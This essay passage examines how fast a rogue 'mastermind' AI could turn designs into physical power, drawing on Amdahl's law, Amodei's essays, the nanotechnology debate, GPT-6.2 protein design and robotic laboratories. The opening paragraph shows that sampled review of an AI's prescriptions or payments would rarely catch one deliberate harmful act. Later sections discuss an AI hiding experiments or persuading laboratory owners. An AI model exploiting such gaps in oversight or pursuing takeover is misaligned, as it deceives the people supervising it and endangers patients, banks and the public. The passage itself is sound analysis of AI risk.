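Utah agreed to this openly, and nobody had to manipulate it. Loosening the supervision as evidence accumulates is a sensible way to introduce a new tool. But looser supervision often means checking only a sample of decisions, which is much better at revealing frequent mistakes than rare ones. Suppose an AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a week and a physician checked 20 of them. If 1% were wrong, the physician would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one within six months. If the AI made a single harmful choice on purpose, the chance of catching it would be 2%. The same odds would apply if a bank checked an AI's payments this way, and a single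 bad payment could lose the bank a lot of money.

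## How fast can ideas become physical things?

An AI that had people's help, whether because it had persuaded them or because a company had put it in charge, would still have to wait while someone built and tested its designs. The length of that wait matters to the mastermind picture because a slow project gives people more time to notice and stop it.

### Why faster thinking may not mean faster building

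The computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job can never save more time than that part takes. If thinking makes up a share *p* of a project, and an AI thinks *s* times as fast as the people it replaces, the whole project gets faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a project needs 30 weeks of thought and 70 weeks of waiting for experiments. An AI that thought ten times as fast would finish in 73 weeks instead of 100. One that thought infinitely fast would still need 70 weeks, only 1.43 times faster than the original 100. For this project, the 10,000-fold speedup that Yudkowsky and Soares think physics allows would save only about three more weeks than a tenfold speedup.

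If better thinking also halved the 70 weeks of experiments, the project would take 35 weeks, making it about 2.9 times as fast as it was originally. To finish ten times as fast, the AI would have to eliminate 60 of those 70 weeks. Disagreements about how fast an AI could develop technology are therefore largely about how many experiments intelligence can make unnecessary.

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept the arithmetic but think a very fast mind would notice that it was spending its time waiting and would look for ways to wait less. It might find the answer in existing data, replace a slow test with a quick one, run many rough tests at once, or combine several tests and separate the results afterwards.

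An engineer can also skip a test by preparing for every answer. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, GPS satellites carried two clocks, one that followed Einstein's theory and one that didn't. This works well for a single open question, but ten open yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and building a separate version of a factory for each would be impractical.

Their main historical example is the Human Genome Project, which scientists expected to take fifteen years. It finished two years early, a saving of only 13%, and most of the mapping happened in the last two years, after methods and equipment had improved. People did overcome the bottleneck, but developing the better machines took them about a decade. A faster thinker might have shortened that decade, but it would also have had to build and test the machines.

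### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, tried to work out how fast "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could change the world. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagined millions of copies of an AI that was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He compared intelligence to the pilots in an air force, who are no use without planes, and named five things that could play the part of the planes:

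- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't begin until earlier ones have finished.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments can hold back a technology that works, as Amodei thinks they did with nuclear power and supersonic flight.
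- **Physical laws.** Nothing can travel faster than light, for example.

Of these limits, only physical laws are absolute. An AI might ease the others by learning to use cell cultures for experiments that now require live animals, designing a larger particle accelerator, or helping governments improve clinical trials. Amodei therefore expects these limits to hold an AI back severely at first and less over time.

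Dario Amodei predicts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. This depends on his claims that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, are behind more than half of progress in the field, and that more talented researchers would make them ten times as often. His best example is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that comes from the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known of that system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. They spent part of that time finding out by experiment what the system did in bacteria. An AI would have needed those results too, even if it could then have thought of gene editing sooner.

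Amodei is more open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years than to a hundred years of progress in one. This makes sense if many projects can run at the same time but each needs a minimum number of steps in sequence. Suppose a discovery takes five six-month rounds of experiments. A thousand laboratories could make a thousand such discoveries in two and a half years, but none in the first two years.

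He applies similar reasoning to clinical trials, which he thinks are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The number of patients needed to detect an effect is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. The first Covid-19 vaccines worked very well, and regulators approved them in about nine months. But a larger effect doesn't always appear sooner. A drug against ageing might take decades to test, unless researchers found an early sign in the body that reliably predicted the result.

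Some critics think Amodei understates the limits on progress, and others think he may overstate them. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, predicts slower progress because human failings and existing institutions will get in the way more than he allows. In the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one participant doubted that anyone could be confident that a bottleneck had no way round it, because AIs might put more intellectual work into it than civilisation has ever put into any topic. Neither side offers a way to measure how strong the limits are.

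Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* extended his prediction from biology and medicine to science and the economy in general, according to Techno-Science's *What if AI made researchers and engineers more indispensable than ever?*. In his earlier essay, he described medicine as unusual because people generally use new treatments once they exist, whereas many other technologies fail to spread even though they work. The wider prediction therefore needs more support than the original one. Techno-Science adds that discoveries could accumulate faster than people could test them and turn them into products.

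Amodei was describing an AI that obeys the law and has the open support of its owners. A rogue AI could ignore the rules on clinical trials, but it would have to hide its work. It could therefore use fewer laboratories and would find it harder to ask for help when an experiment went wrong.

### The nanotechnology dispute

People have argued about these limits for decades in the case of nanotechnology, which aims to build machines on the scale of molecules. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines that would position molecules precisely, whereas chemists usually mix substances and let the molecules collide at random. He proposed that such machines could eventually build almost anything, including copies of themselves.

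The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley objected that the machines' fingers would be too fat to fit between atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied in 2003 that his designs had no such fingers, and that living cells already assemble molecules without them. Smalley answered that controlling atoms in this way would take "something very much like an enzyme", a protein that drives chemical reactions in cells. Enzymes generally work in water, and Smalley thought this would rule out making materials such as steel or silicon crystals. The online post *Grey goo is unlikely* quotes his enzyme remark against more recent claims about nanotechnology.

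Yudkowsky made nanotechnology part of the argument about superintelligence. In one of his scenarios, now more than ten years old, a superintelligence works out how proteins fold and designs some that form a crude molecular factory. The factory makes better tools, which make better ones still, until the AI has machines as tough as diamond and no longer needs anyone's money or help. DeepMind's AlphaFold has largely completed the first step, as it can predict the shapes of most proteins, but nobody has built the factories. This shows that protein folding was far from the only obstacle, though it doesn't show what a superintelligence could do, because AlphaFold is only a specialised tool.

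titotal, the physicist who wrote about the falling apple, looked into how far the research had got in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). In the early 2000s a group led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle set out to build structures from diamond a few atoms at a time. They hoped to complete three of their four stages by 2023 and have nanofactories on sale by 2030. Nearly everyone in the group worked on theory. The one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Apparently only one group anywhere had managed to take a picture of the atoms on the surface they needed, so experimenters could not have told whether they had put anything in the right place. Until somebody solved that problem, the group's calculations about the best tool were of no practical use.

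The calculations were also uncertain. In one simulation, a tool that was supposed to leave two carbon atoms on a diamond surface failed four times out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, it succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe. The exact equations are far too difficult to solve for large groups of atoms, so researchers use approximations, and even these can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. With one common method, the amount of computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so a computer 1,000 times as powerful can handle only about ten times as many atoms.

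titotal guessed that molecular factories were at least 60 years away at the 2023 pace, if they were possible at all. An AI would speed up the calculations, but people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and trace any contamination. titotal deliberately left an intelligence explosion out of the estimate, and one reader complained that this avoided the real disagreement. Others argued over whether people should worry less once one proposed route fails, and one reader thought they should, at least a little.

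Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* that molecular factories already exist. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and their population can double in less than a day. They contain ribosomes, which can make an enormous variety of proteins by following instructions. Proteins can help build things that aren't protein, such as bone. This may get around Smalley's objection, since soft machines that work in water could make the first tools for building harder ones.

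Yudkowsky and Soares also think engineers could greatly improve on biology, because evolution can only make small changes to what already exists. For example, the nerve that connects a giraffe's brain to its throat runs down the neck and back up. In 1998 Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell that would, in theory, deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of real ones.

Living cells are excellent evidence that tiny machines can copy themselves. They are weaker evidence for machines made of diamond, and they don't show how long a designer would need. Another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples shows that engineering can lag decades behind what physics allows. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman correctly calculated that all the world's books could physically fit into a speck of dust 1/200 of an inch wide. More than sixty years later, a two-terabyte memory card holds about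 a 57th as much information and takes up more space.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a machine can be physically possible but out of reach for the first superintelligence. Their best guess is that the problem is mostly one of thinking, and that the testing wouldn't take very long. They don't give a calculation for this guess, and they say their book's case doesn't depend on it. The post *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* argues the opposite, mainly on the grounds that the data an AI would need are so specific that only experiments on nanomachines could provide them. If so, an AI would struggle to collect the data under cover of some other project, and people would have a chance to delay it.

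### What AI-designed proteins show

AI can now design parts for the earliest stage of Yudkowsky's scenario, though only simple ones. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five medical targets. OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 of the proteins. According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), 35 (10.9%) attached to the right target.

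At that rate, a laboratory needs about nine trials for each success. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent trials is

1 − (1 − 0.109)ⁿ,

which reaches 95% at about 26 trials. At a hit rate of 1%, it would take about 300. Good design therefore saves a lot of material and money. It may save much less time, because a laboratory with enough equipment can test 300 proteins at once about as quickly as it can test 26. The calendar time depends more on how many rounds of testing have to follow one another.

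An average also hides large differences between targets. Eighteen of the 35 successes were for one target, and only one was for another. If Onava tested about the same number of proteins for each, the hit rate was around 28% for the easiest target and 1.6% for the hardest. A 95% chance of at least one success would then take about ten trials for the easiest target and 190 for the hardest.

The success rate would matter much more for a machine with many new parts. If a design needed ten new proteins, each with a 10.9% chance of working, a laboratory that tested them separately would need about 92 trials on average. If it could only test the finished machine, the chance that all ten worked would be 0.109¹⁰, or about one in four billion. An AI building something complicated would therefore have strong reasons to test each part as it went along, which takes more rounds and gives people more chances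 to notice.

GPT-6.2 also relied on specialised models, which turned its shapes into sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and helped choose which sequences to test. An earlier study of one such model, RFdiffusion, reported a higher hit rate. But Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets* (2026) that a team can raise its hit rate by choosing candidates more strictly or by using a looser definition of binding.

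GPT-6.2 was better at designing proteins that attach to a target when it started from one that already worked. When it redesigned part of an existing antibody, 128 of 182 versions (70%) still attached. For three completely new protein shapes, 14 of 107 (13%) did. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* (2026) reports that some scientists suspect language models partly reproduce their training data, which fits this pattern. The pattern would also fit a simpler explanation, that changing a working design is easier than making a new one.

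A protein can attach to its target without changing what the target does, and OpenAI says researchers would still have to study how stable and selective the proteins are and what effects they have in the body. A part for a molecular factory would have to do something harder, such as moving other molecules into place. Simulation can't yet replace physical tests of proteins. In *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, OpenAI warned that computer-only tests of protein models are often of limited value because a better score may not make a protein more useful in the real world.

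### Laboratories without people

Robots may help if people are the slow part of an experiment. The pulses in the laser experiments that Claude ran at Yale were very short, so most of the time it saved was time people would have spent adjusting settings, looking at results or sleeping.

Automation would help less with experiments that are inherently slow. In the earlier project with 70 weeks of waiting, if 20 of those weeks are spent growing cells and the other 50 waiting for people, instant thought and perfect robots would cut the project from 100 weeks to 20, a fivefold gain. To finish sooner, the AI would need to replace the experiment with a faster one or do without it.

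Robots can also produce results faster than anyone can check them. In 2023 A-Lab's developers reported that the robotic laboratory in Berkeley had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the measurements and concluded that A-Lab's software had misidentified most of the materials and that the rest were already known. A more capable AI could correct that kind of mistake.

A mastermind would also have to get hold of such a laboratory. As titotal points out, building a large robotic laboratory is a huge undertaking, and an AI couldn't use nanotechnology to build the laboratory it needed to invent nanotechnology. The AI could rent time in someone else's laboratory or persuade the owners to let it run theirs, but the owners would have records of what it ordered and made.

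### How fast industry could grow

A working prototype gives an AI little power until someone can mass-produce it. News India Times' *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence* (2026) uses the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to show how much this can cost. The famous physicists worked at Los Alamos, which accounted for about 4% of the project's cost of almost $2 billion. About 80% went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium.

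The share of money spent on something doesn't show how much of the time it took, and the plants also depended on new ideas. Still, a mastermind with few resources would need to find the other 96% of the money somewhere. The same column argues that intelligence needs feedback, citing the Wright brothers, who beat a much better-funded rival to powered flight partly by testing up to 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. The example also supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because the Wrights had replaced slow, dangerous flights with quick, cheap tests.

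People who expect very rapid growth usually begin with the supply of researchers. *A golden age of science is coming*, an article in the economics newsletter Noahpinion, cites research suggesting that the expansion of American science lowered researchers' average ability by 37% to 53%, because the most able people had already joined. Copies of an AI don't get worse as their number rises. Forethought, a research organisation, argues in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. It expects the resulting problems to arrive faster than human institutions can deal with them, leaving little time for trial and error.

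For industry to grow at a similar pace, machines would have to build more machines. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which he calculated could double in size within weeks in an economy with plenty of robot labour. Epoch AI also mentions economic arguments that advanced AI could raise world output by more than 30% a year. At 30%, output would grow almost fourteenfold in a decade and double about every 2.6 years, compared with about every 23 years at 3%.

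Economists who doubt this often use the same reasoning as Amdahl. If AI made half of everything people buy free to produce, but people still wanted all goods in the same proportions, the economy could only double, because the other half would take as much work as before. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2017 that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. People can partly escape this limit by buying more of what has become cheap. And if AI could do 99% of the work, the limit would still allow the economy to grow a hundredfold.

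The same problem could slow Binder's solar power system. If robots could double the number of solar panels every month but needed a year to double the supply of some essential part, they would soon have panels they could not use. Doubling every month is physically possible, since algae do it, but algae, unlike the solar power system, don't need mines or chip factories.

Epoch AI's main complaint is that hardly anyone has worked out how difficult particular technologies would be to build. Cotra, for example, expects a large population of superhuman AIs to develop something like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI would like researchers to choose one technology, state how many AIs there are and what tools they have, and then estimate how long the work would take. It cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed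 for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. His calculation was correct, but it could not be used to predict when such a rocket would be built. Epoch AI admits that it chose this example because it was a success.

For a mastermind, the time its factories take to double their output would matter more than almost any other figure. An AI whose factories produced a millionth of the world's industrial output would need about 20 doublings to match the rest of the world, since 2²⁰ is about a million. That would take about 20 months if output doubled every month, or about 20 years if it doubled every year. In the slower case, the AI would depend for most of that time on people who could refuse to sell it parts.
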